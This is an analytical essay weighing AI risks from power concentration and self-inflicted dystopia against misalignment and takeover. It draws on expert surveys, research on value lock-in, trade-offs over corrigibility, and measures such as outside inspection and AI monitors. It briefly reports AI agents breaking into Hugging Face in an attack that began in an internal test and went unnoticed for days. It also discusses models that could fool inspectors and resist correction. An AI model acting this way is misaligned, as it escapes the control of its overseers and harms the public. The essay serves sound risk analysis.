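Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about the paper, asks whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power would be bad at all. The industrial revolution reduced the influence of the aristocracy, and few people now regret it. But the comparison depends on who gains the power. Aristocrats lost theirs mainly to other people, who could use it to improve their lives. If human power passed to institutions that served nobody, no such benefit would offset the loss.

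On this argument, people could become unable to restrain AI systems even if every system did what its developers and users intended, so loss of control would not always be an extreme case of technical failure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. For example, a manager might have perfect control of the company's software while voters were losing control of the economy.

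### If people chose to build it

The claim that every AI disaster is a social failure, because people chose to build the AI, is true by definition, so no event could count against it. If an "aligned" system is defined as one that always does what is best for humanity, the opposite claim, that every disaster is a technical failure, is also true by definition. Even a coup or an underclass that people used AI to create would be a technical failure, because an aligned system would have refused to help.

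People also choose to build aeroplanes, but investigators still distinguish a crash caused by a crack that no inspection could have found from one caused by an airline skipping an inspection. The first calls for better detection and the second for better enforcement. Attributing both to the decision to fly would not help prevent either.

The reply has some content if choosing not to build AI is a real option. In the race, a 2 per cent risk remains even when both laboratories test. If governments could enforce a ban, allowing the race would mean accepting that risk, and people could reasonably argue about whether the prize was worth it. If nobody could enforce a ban, it would be hard to say whose decision should have been different.

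An outcome that nobody wanted and nobody could have prevented alone is harder to classify. When both laboratories skip testing, each has chosen the better of its two options given what its rival did, but the result is an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe that neither chose. A laboratory that tested alone could have cut the risk to 10 per cent, leaving itself 24 worse off, but it could not have cut it to 2 per cent.

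Whether the result counts as a social choice depends on whether the people involved could decide together. Chin and colleagues treat a group's inability to come together and choose goals as one way of losing control. Two laboratories that cannot make a binding agreement have lost control in this way. But if both are in a country whose working legislature could have imposed a penalty of 25 and did not, the omission was a social choice.

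The answer is less clear for a race between the United States and China, because no authority stands above both. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that an international agreement needs a shared view of the problem, a way to monitor compliance and a credible way to punish violations. These requirements are demanding, but they point out that governments did agree on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The more feasible an agreement is, the more reasonable it is to call the failure to reach one a choice.

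During gradual disempowerment, people could lose the ability to choose. A legislature might be able to slow automation while the government still needs human workers and taxpayers, but be unable to do so twenty years later. Its members could then truthfully say they had no choice, even though their predecessors had been able to act.

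## What do experts and the public expect?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk, who gave social and technical dangers almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If nobody takes new precautions, they put the chance at 18 per cent for concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits, and about 17 per cent for misaligned AI.

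### How the panel worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Participants can then correct misunderstandings and learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most famous. 214 people completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

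The experts rated 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so an expert who put 18 points on "catastrophic" saw an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

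| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures | Social choice or technical failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Either, since the definition covers malicious users, misaligned systems and accidents |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Social choice (misuse) |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% | 11% | Social choice |
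| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Technical failure |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | A social cause of technical failure |

The 17 per cent figure for misalignment is calculated from a reported fall of 8 percentage points to 9 per cent. Even with pragmatic measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment, which they rated separately from power centralisation, and at 12 per cent for environmental harm. Without new measures, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

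Power centralisation is ahead of misalignment in both columns, by one point and then by two, but these gaps are too small to be good evidence that a self-inflicted dystopia is the likelier disaster. The 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, so another sample of equally qualified experts could easily have reversed the order.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. If 20 of 80 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent and the other 60 put it at 4 per cent, the average would be 18 per cent, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation.

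Adding up the social risks and comparing them with the technical ones would not show which group is more dangerous either. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions that the categories overlap and advises against combining the figures into one. For example, a race between laboratories that ended with a misaligned system attacking the power supply could count in three or four categories. If the 18 larger risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If they were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the figure for the largest risk alone.

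### What counted as a catastrophe

A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence, a loss of at least $100 billion, a total surveillance state, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The organisers told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland.

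These outcomes differ greatly in severity. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3 per cent of what the United States produces in a year. One expert complained that a million software engineers on $100,000 each losing a year's work would count as a catastrophe on this scale, though it could easily happen on the way to a flourishing society. Another expert, explaining a rating for power centralisation, gave the example of investors losing money when the largest AI companies drive out start-ups. The expert rated these losses "severe", one level below catastrophic, but they are much less serious than a permanent underclass.

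The financial scale also had a gap between severe losses, which ended at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which began at $100 billion. One expert asked what to do about losses in between, and one who wrote about fraud treated $20 billion a year as already catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They also acknowledge that the different kinds of catastrophe may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

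The study therefore does not show whether a permanent dystopia or extinction is more likely. Two sets of invented proportions, both consistent with the experts' answers, illustrate this. If one in 100 catastrophes from power centralisation led to a permanent dystopia and one in 20 catastrophes from misalignment led to extinction, the chance of such a dystopia would be 0.18 per cent and the chance of extinction 0.85 per cent. If the proportions were swapped, the dystopia would have a 0.9 per cent chance and extinction 0.17 per cent.

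The 2030 horizon makes the comparison even harder. A self-inflicted dystopia is by definition lasting, and nobody could tell in 2030 whether a society that had become very unequal would stay that way. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages may behave normally until machines can do most tasks, which could happen after 2030. A superintelligence that nobody can correct could also arrive after 2030. Saeri and colleagues sensibly chose five years so that experts could base their answers on visible trends, but the figures therefore mostly describe harm that could occur before either of the outcomes people fear most.

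### Specialists rating their own subjects

Experts estimated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272, 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation, 66 in inequality and employment, and 125 in misalignment. The figures of 18 and 17 per cent therefore come from two groups that only partly overlap. People often study a danger because it worries them, and if misalignment specialists were more or less alarmist than power specialists, the comparison would be wrong by that amount.

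Another question avoids this problem because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent. Misalignment was not in the top five. Experts chose power centralisation nearly twice as often as the 12.5 per cent expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

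This is the study's best evidence that experts worry more about social choice, but more than three-quarters of them left power centralisation out of their top three. The list also splits the vote among similar worries. Experts afraid of losing control of AI could choose misalignment, dangerous capabilities (which got 21.6 per cent), multi-agent risks or loss of human agency, while those afraid of a dystopia could choose power centralisation, inequality, or disinformation and surveillance.

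The panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, because some members volunteered through a public form and only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track took part. It also underrepresents some regions. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. One expert wrote that the global south was "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI in the north, but very few people living there were on the panel to estimate how likely that was.

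### The reasons they gave

With pragmatic measures, the chance of catastrophe falls by about 47 per cent for misalignment and 39 per cent for power centralisation. Some experts gave reasons for thinking power would be hard to spread. One wrote that AI companies are often best placed to capture the technology's benefits, which gives them the means to stay ahead. Another argued that pragmatic measures would focus on safety, not competition, and that antitrust cases move slowly. A third noted that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38 per cent of the S&P 500 index of large American firms, but conceded that this might be a bubble.

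These are good reasons to expect concentration to persist, though a high share price is not a catastrophe. The gap between 47 and 39 per cent is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a new regulator. They add that a large fall could mean a risk is easy to reduce, work on it has already begun, or it simply started high. Power centralisation started slightly higher than misalignment but fell slightly less, so the starting point can't explain the difference, though sampling error could explain it.

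The experts disagreed more fundamentally about misalignment. Some doubted that AI had goals of its own, and one thought any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model. Another expert expected that by 2030 AI could independently do engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would make sustained attacks on infrastructure possible. Several doubted that current safety methods would help much.

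All the respondents answered in late 2025, at least eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Saeri and colleagues repeated the survey now, the estimate for misalignment would probably be higher.

A few experts described dangers that involve both social choice and technical failure. One put the chance of catastrophe from the loss of human agency at 10 per cent, and thought pragmatic measures would lower it only to 5 per cent because cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another expected millions of interacting AI agents to produce behaviour that nobody had intended, at a point when people relied on them too much to switch them off. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, similarly calls the AI race "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

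### Lower estimates from forecasters

The panel consisted of people who study AI risk, not people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues point out that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have predicted other events unusually well. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Even the top of that range is about a fiftieth of the panel's figure for power centralisation.

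Different definitions could explain much of this. One tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, while the panel's threshold was a million deaths or a large financial loss. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but that is a loose standard, since an estimate of 18 per cent would meet it even if the forecasters' figure was 2 per cent.

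The same paper cites an older estimate, from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, of roughly a 3 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. The institute published it in 2023, before companies let AI agents work by themselves for days, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also leaves out dystopias that people survive. Most earlier surveys covered the danger from AI as a whole, so they are little help in comparing its causes.

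### The public's position

Saeri and colleagues asked the experts how vulnerable different groups were to the risks, but did not ask the general public what it expected. The experts rated AI users, and people affected by others' use of AI, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They agreed that users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

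The experts assigned responsibility very differently, giving most of it to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and at most a moderate amount to users. One expert argued that people who are merely affected by AI have neither the freedom nor the influence to reduce the risk. That is true of individuals, but an electorate has more influence because it can replace the government.

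One expert thought that employers who replace workers with AI should be responsible for those workers, rather than the companies that develop it. Nobody expects solar panel makers to look after coal miners, the expert wrote, so chatbot makers should not have to protect call-centre workers. The analogy is fair for a single industry, but if AI did most paid work, employers would be relying on the same few developers, who might have most of the money.

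Voters' attitudes toward AI are only indirect evidence of which danger they expect. Boaz Barak sees dislike of AI in both American parties, but that dislike is consistent with either danger. People may dislike AI because it threatens their jobs, seems unsafe, or annoys them.

### Why the experts disagree

If experts disagreed mainly about values, better evidence would do little to bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in Lex Fridman Podcast interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026. The American podcast's guests include many AI researchers and executives.

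Language models broke each guest's arguments into conclusions and their premises. A premise could be a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. The models also filled in steps that guests had left unstated. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

The models then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic, even if the two guests had never met, and looked for where the arguments conflicted. Some conflicts result from others. For example, two people may disagree about whether a safety law is urgent because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Koçak and colleagues call the underlying conflict a root disagreement, and the table gives the share of each kind.

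| Kind of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk, and more than four-fifths of those on jobs, are about forecasts or causes. Values play a small part in both debates. They seem to matter more in the debate about AI companions, where guests disagree about whether a relationship with a machine can be real, though that sample was small.

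The podcast's guests were more pessimistic about existential risk than about jobs. Of their 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Of their 120 conclusions about jobs, 36 were pessimistic and 66 optimistic. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people close to AI mostly fear its social effects, because some guests contributed several conclusions, Fridman chose whom to invite, and job loss is not the same as a lasting dystopia.

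In one of the pairs on existential risk, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, disagrees with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop defences along the way. For instance, he expects your AI assistant to block other AI systems that try to manipulate you, as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, while rewriting itself.

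Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for safety work to keep up, whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether past success in developing countermeasures is relevant to a failure that allows no second attempt. Evidence could settle the first question as AI improves. It is less likely to settle the last in time, because if Yampolskiy is right, decisive evidence would come only from the disaster itself.

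Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman of OpenAI with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman is unconcerned because he thinks AI will also improve jobs, create new ones, and make society richer and better. Dalio agrees that automation is beneficial on average but thinks it will create dangerous inequality that will not correct itself, and he wants governments to treat this as an emergency.

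Two of the four root disagreements between Altman and Dalio are about causes. They differ over whether the gains will spread or stay with a few people, and over whether displaced workers will adjust without government help. These are close to premises 2 and 3 of the argument for a self-inflicted dystopia. The other two disagreements are about values. The men differ over whether the change is desirable given the damage to social stability, and over whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms. Even if both were certain that nine people in ten would gain from AI and one would lose a career, Altman could still call that a success while Dalio called it an emergency.

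Values account for half of the root disagreements in this pair but only 6.7 per cent in the jobs debate as a whole, so the pair is not typical. It is also dated, since Dalio appeared in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367 of a series that now has more than 490. Altman's company has since proposed a public wealth fund, which suggests it no longer expects the gains to spread by themselves.

One objection is that people rarely state their values in interviews, so counting what they say will miss them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method also recovers unstated premises, which made up 42.5 per cent of the value judgments it found. They also cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months, which gave hidden values plenty of time to emerge. That project also found that the experts disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

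That project is also discouraging because the participants hardly changed their minds. Disagreements about forecasts are easier to resolve than disagreements about values only if the forecasts can eventually be checked. We can soon check a prediction about next year's unemployment, but we may have to wait decades to check one about the first superintelligence.

The podcast study is also limited as evidence about which of the two dangers is the main one. It compares optimists with pessimists on a single topic, so it would compare someone who fears mass unemployment with someone who does not. It never compares people who mainly fear that the gains from AI won't be shared with people who mainly fear losing control of it. Values could matter much more in that disagreement. Two people who agreed on every probability might still disagree about whether a permanent underclass of billions would be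 nearly as bad as extinction or far better, which no forecast could resolve.

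## How should effort be divided between the two risks?

As the earlier example of two possible government programmes showed, the more likely danger need not take priority. Priority can also depend on the size of each loss and the chance of recovering from it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a self-inflicted dystopia has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would destroy 30 per cent of the future's value, but people would have a 50 per cent chance of recovering fully. An AI takeover has only a 5 per cent chance of happening, but it would destroy all of that value permanently. The expected loss from each risk is its probability multiplied by the share of value lost and the chance of no recovery.

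| | Probability | Loss | Chance of no recovery | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dystopia with an even chance of recovery | 20% | 0.3 | 50% | 0.03 |
| Permanent dystopia | 20% | 0.3 | 100% | 0.06 |
| Takeover | 5% | 1 | 100% | 0.05 |

The dystopia is four times as likely as the takeover, but its expected loss is smaller unless the chance of recovery falls below one in six. With an even chance of recovery, its expected loss would still be larger if the dystopia destroyed more than half of the future's value, and people with different values will disagree about whether it would.

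The best division of money also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls. A simple assumption is that each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of the original risk, say a tenth. The benefit of another dollar is then proportional to the risk's expected loss divided by current spending on it. The best split is therefore proportional to the expected losses, which gives the dystopia 3/8 of the budget, or 38 per cent. If the chance of recovering from the dystopia is zero instead of a half, its share rises to 6/11, or 55 per cent. It then gets the larger share, but only about a sixth of the budget moves.

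This split applies to everyone's combined spending. If others already spend nine-tenths of the money on one risk, a new donor should give to the other.

### Would a dystopia last?

Oppressive governments have usually fallen or changed. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic services, but within a few years of her death Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Rulers die, their heirs want something else, soldiers and officials refuse orders, new inventions upset the economy, and foreign rivals invade or set a better example.

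The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought, a research organisation, that AI could remove all of these causes of change. He draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AI system that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then give it command of the police and army, including their robots. The power would store copies of the system in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. Later systems might drift from their original goals, so the power would reload the first copy from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

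A ruler might also live indefinitely, or design the next generation to approve of the regime. MacAskill thinks such a dictatorship would need no surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. It would then be what Ord calls a desired dystopia, even if it began as an enforced one.

None of this has to be ready on the day someone seizes power. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and those twenty to secure itself for the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period. The chance that it never loses power is then about 81 per cent. If the chance of losing power stayed at 10 per cent in every period, the government would almost certainly fall eventually.

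The argument has weaknesses. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes. Permanent enforcement also requires extremely reliable alignment. If a dictator gave an army to an AI system that was only nearly aligned, the system might take over instead of preserving the dictatorship.

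The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill confuses two ways values could become locked in. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid change, or competition with nobody in charge might settle on whichever values spread best. People might recover from the first by overthrowing the dictator, but ending a competitive process, such as a race between firms to cut wages, would take an agreement among the competitors.

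The chance of recovery therefore depends on the kind of dystopia. A very unequal country with free elections resembles the first row of the table, while a dictatorship with an AI police force resembles the second. This is another reason to prioritize protecting elections and preventing coups over reducing inequality that voters could still reverse.

The figures for a takeover are uncertain too. MacAskill points out that an AI which disempowered or killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. The loss is total only if that civilisation is worthless. If it were worth 0.4 as much as a good human future, the expected loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.03, the same as for the dystopia with an even chance of recovery. Most people would value it much less, but that is a judgment about which civilisations are good, as is the claim that a dictatorship would be worse than a democracy.

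### Futures that people survive

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that far more value is at stake in improving the futures in which people survive than in preventing catastrophe. He multiplies two quantities. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment or anything else that would make the future nearly worthless. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if people avoid these outcomes, as a percentage of the best future they could feasibly achieve.

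Suppose Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 10 per cent, which MacAskill says is close to his view. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

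The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, gives a ratio of only 1.9 if Surviving is 65 per cent and Flourishing is 50 per cent, but 9,801 if they are 99 and 1 per cent.

Even a ratio of 36 would not show that sharing AI's gains is 36 times as important as preventing a takeover. MacAskill thinks a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of the best. People could share AI's gains perfectly fairly and still miss most of the 72 points, for example by mistreating conscious machines or making poor use of the resources in space. His list of promising work includes preventing human concentration of power but nothing about taxes or incomes.

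The supplement also argues that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. For example, a world might be equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and Flourishing at 1 per cent. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, the world is 95 per cent likely to be the badly run one. The future they saved is worth 1.9 per cent of the best on average, about a fifth of the 10 per cent they might have expected.

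How far this applies to AI depends on why a takeover would happen. If the cause were reckless government, preventing the takeover would still leave people with a reckless government. But if alignment is very hard, well-run countries could fail at it too, and saving them would be worth much more.

MacAskill and his colleagues also think that work on Flourishing is more neglected than work on Surviving, and the supplement gives a guess of 10 to 100 times. The American government values a life at about $10 million when judging safety measures. At that value, removing a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone in the country dies would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. Governments spend far less than that, but they would probably spend more if the danger became obvious, whereas few people feel a comparable urgency about the distant future.

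That guess does not fit economic distribution, since taxes and welfare take up much of ordinary politics. But parts of a well-known problem can still be neglected. For instance, many people work against autocracy, but very few work on preventing coups that rely on AI.

MacAskill says the strongest objection is that nobody knows how much such work can achieve, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. One company can pay for alignment research by itself. Better rules for space or for conscious machines would require many governments to agree, and would leave some people worse off. A new field also takes years to develop, and superintelligence might arrive first.

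### When one remedy makes the other danger worse

Alignment research could make a dystopia more likely, because anyone planning an AI-enabled coup needs AI that obeys. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work, and argue that many current ways of making an AI takeover less likely would probably make catastrophic misuse more likely.

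They do not think the conflict is inevitable. If an AI system gave weight to everyone's interests, its operators could not use it against anyone. A system with only limited goals, such as finishing a task by tonight, could also be safer because it would have less reason to seek power. Training a system to behave consistently when someone tries to trick it might reduce misuse without giving its operators any new powers.

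Many alignment methods work for whoever uses them. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. A company can use this to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else with enough access to the model can undo it with a little more training. The researchers who introduced a version in which an AI model does the rating acknowledged that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

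Efforts to reduce the two risks conflict most over corrigibility, which is people's ability to correct a system after they build it. Developers without this ability might be unable to fix a system with a harmful goal, but the same ability could let a thief or a new government give a harmless system a harmful goal. A system designed to resist such changes would be harder to misuse, but also harder for its developers to correct.

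Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion "necessarily speculative", and it does not justify abandoning alignment research. If that research halved the 5 per cent chance of takeover in the first example, it would save 0.025 of the future's value. A permanent dystopia that lost 0.3 of that value would outweigh this gain only if the research raised the chance of dystopia by more than about 8 percentage points. An increase that large is possible if nobody limits who commands the AI systems, so money for alignment is better spent alongside work on those limits.

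Access to AI creates a similar conflict. Boaz Barak's Windows on Theory essay places policies on a scale from control, which limits the best models to a few trusted parties, to distribution, which makes them widely available. The table shows the likely effects of four policies.

| | Takeover | Misuse by outsiders | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better alignment with operators' wishes | Less likely | More likely if outsiders get access | More likely |
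| Only governments and trusted firms get the best models | Unclear: fewer people run them, but fewer would notice a failure | Less likely | More likely |
| Anyone can download the best models | Unclear: more people can study them, but nobody can recall them | More likely | Less likely |
| Everyone pauses development | Less likely if safety research catches up | Less likely to worsen | Unclear: a pause could protect today's leading companies |

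Barak's priorities depend on the danger. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, at least in the long run. Companies neglect security because programmers are expensive and new features sell better, but cheap AI programmers could work on both. A small hospital that cannot afford security staff could have AI monitor its network all night. He therefore wants to get good tools to defenders at least as much as he wants to keep them from attackers.

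He is less sure about biological weapons. Besides information, attackers need materials and equipment, which many of them may be able to get. He thinks restricting what models will explain can only delay attackers, because freely available models keep improving. Governments should use the delay to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine production.

Barak relies on monitoring as well as refusals for models on general release. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the only risk were a refusal, but would hesitate if the attempt might expose the whole plan. Monitoring customers threatens their privacy, so he proposes that only AI monitors read their data, under strict rules about what the monitors may report.

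Barak works for OpenAI, which profits from selling access widely. Still, his warning that failures in closed settings can go unnoticed fits the July attack, which began in an internal test and went on for days before OpenAI noticed. His case for wide release is weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since a single monitoring failure might be enough to let that happen.

### Measures that reduce both risks

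Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for policies that make either takeover or misuse less likely without making the other more likely. Their examples include inspections by outsiders before a company releases a model, a legal duty to publish a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use), and clear liability for harm.

Outside inspection is the best example of work that addresses both risks, because some of the same checks apply to each. An inspector looking for a harmful goal that a model acquired by accident might also find a secret loyalty that an executive put there on purpose. Records of who can change a model would help explain an accident or expose a plot. But inspectors need full access, independence from the company, and tests that a clever model cannot fool. No such tests are fully reliable yet, so inspection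 also depends on technical research.

Slowing the race between laboratories would also help with both dangers. Companies would have less reason to skip tests, and legislators would have more time to decide who may control powerful systems. Liability has a more uneven effect. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to prevent ordinary accidents and misuse, but there might be no court to hear the case after a takeover.

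Public oversight needs limits, because a government that could inspect every laboratory and halt any project would have great power over AI, and its leaders might abuse it. Barak warns that very intrusive checks to verify a pause could also concentrate power. It would be safer if inspectors reported to the legislature as well and published what they could, so that no president or minister controlled all the information. The AI monitors Barak recommends could help with this oversight, but only if they were reliable. This is why he thinks technical safety research would help in most of the bad scenarios he describes, including those about power.

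Timing also affects how to divide the work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that once someone releases an AI powerful enough to take over and inclined to do so, social measures can do little to stop it. Protection against a sudden takeover therefore has to work before release. Measures against misuse can keep working after release, because people can still change who has access, watch for abuse and punish offenders. Voters can also raise a tax that turns out to be too low, as long as elections still work.

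### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics think warnings about extinction take attention away from harm AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought believers in AI catastrophe neglected other dangers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten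 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Reading about existential threats raised people's belief that AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they still thought immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, were more likely.

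One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and that many tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

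This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers much less worried about present harms, but it is weak evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. Participants could also report worrying about every risk at once, whereas newspapers have limited space and a legislature that spends a week on extinction cannot spend the same week on biased hiring software. The experiments did not measure whether editors, legislators or donors give less attention to present harms when they give more to extinction.

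The immediate harms in the study also differ from a self-inflicted dystopia, which may be just as distant and speculative as a takeover. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI next year may never have thought about who will own the machines in 2050.

Warnings about extinction may have the opposite problem of moving too few people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and policy, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public pressure. They find that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. A campaign that began with jobs might therefore win more support for inspecting laboratories, even if its organisers mainly feared an AI takeover. But the voters it recruited might be satisfied with unemployment benefits and lose interest in the inspections.
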